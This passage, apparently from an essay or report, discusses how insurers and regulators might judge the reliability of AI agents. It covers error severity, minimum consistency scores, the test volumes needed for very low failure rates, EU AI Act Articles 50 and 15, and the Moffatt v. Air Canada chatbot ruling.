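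The harm that errors cause matters as well as their number. A wrong refund is easier to reverse than a deleted database, so an agent with permission to delete data needs a stricter limit. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to real work, as aviation authorities do before an aircraft system enters service.

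Ordinary tests can't establish the levels of reliability required in the most dangerous industries. One engineering standard requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit on a single request, testers would have to run about 300,000 independent test cases without a failure. Where an error could be that serious, the insurer would do better to limit what the agent can do.

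The law has so far dealt more with disclosure and responsibility than with repeated testing. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Lawyers have also faced cases for filing invented citations. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from these cases that responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals verify what AI produces, not only on whether they disclosed that it might be wrong.

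Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring consistency. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But the article doesn't set a minimum score or a number of repeated runs. An insurer that wants either can put it in the contract, for example by requiring the supplier to announce each update and keep the old version running until the new one passes the insurer's own test.
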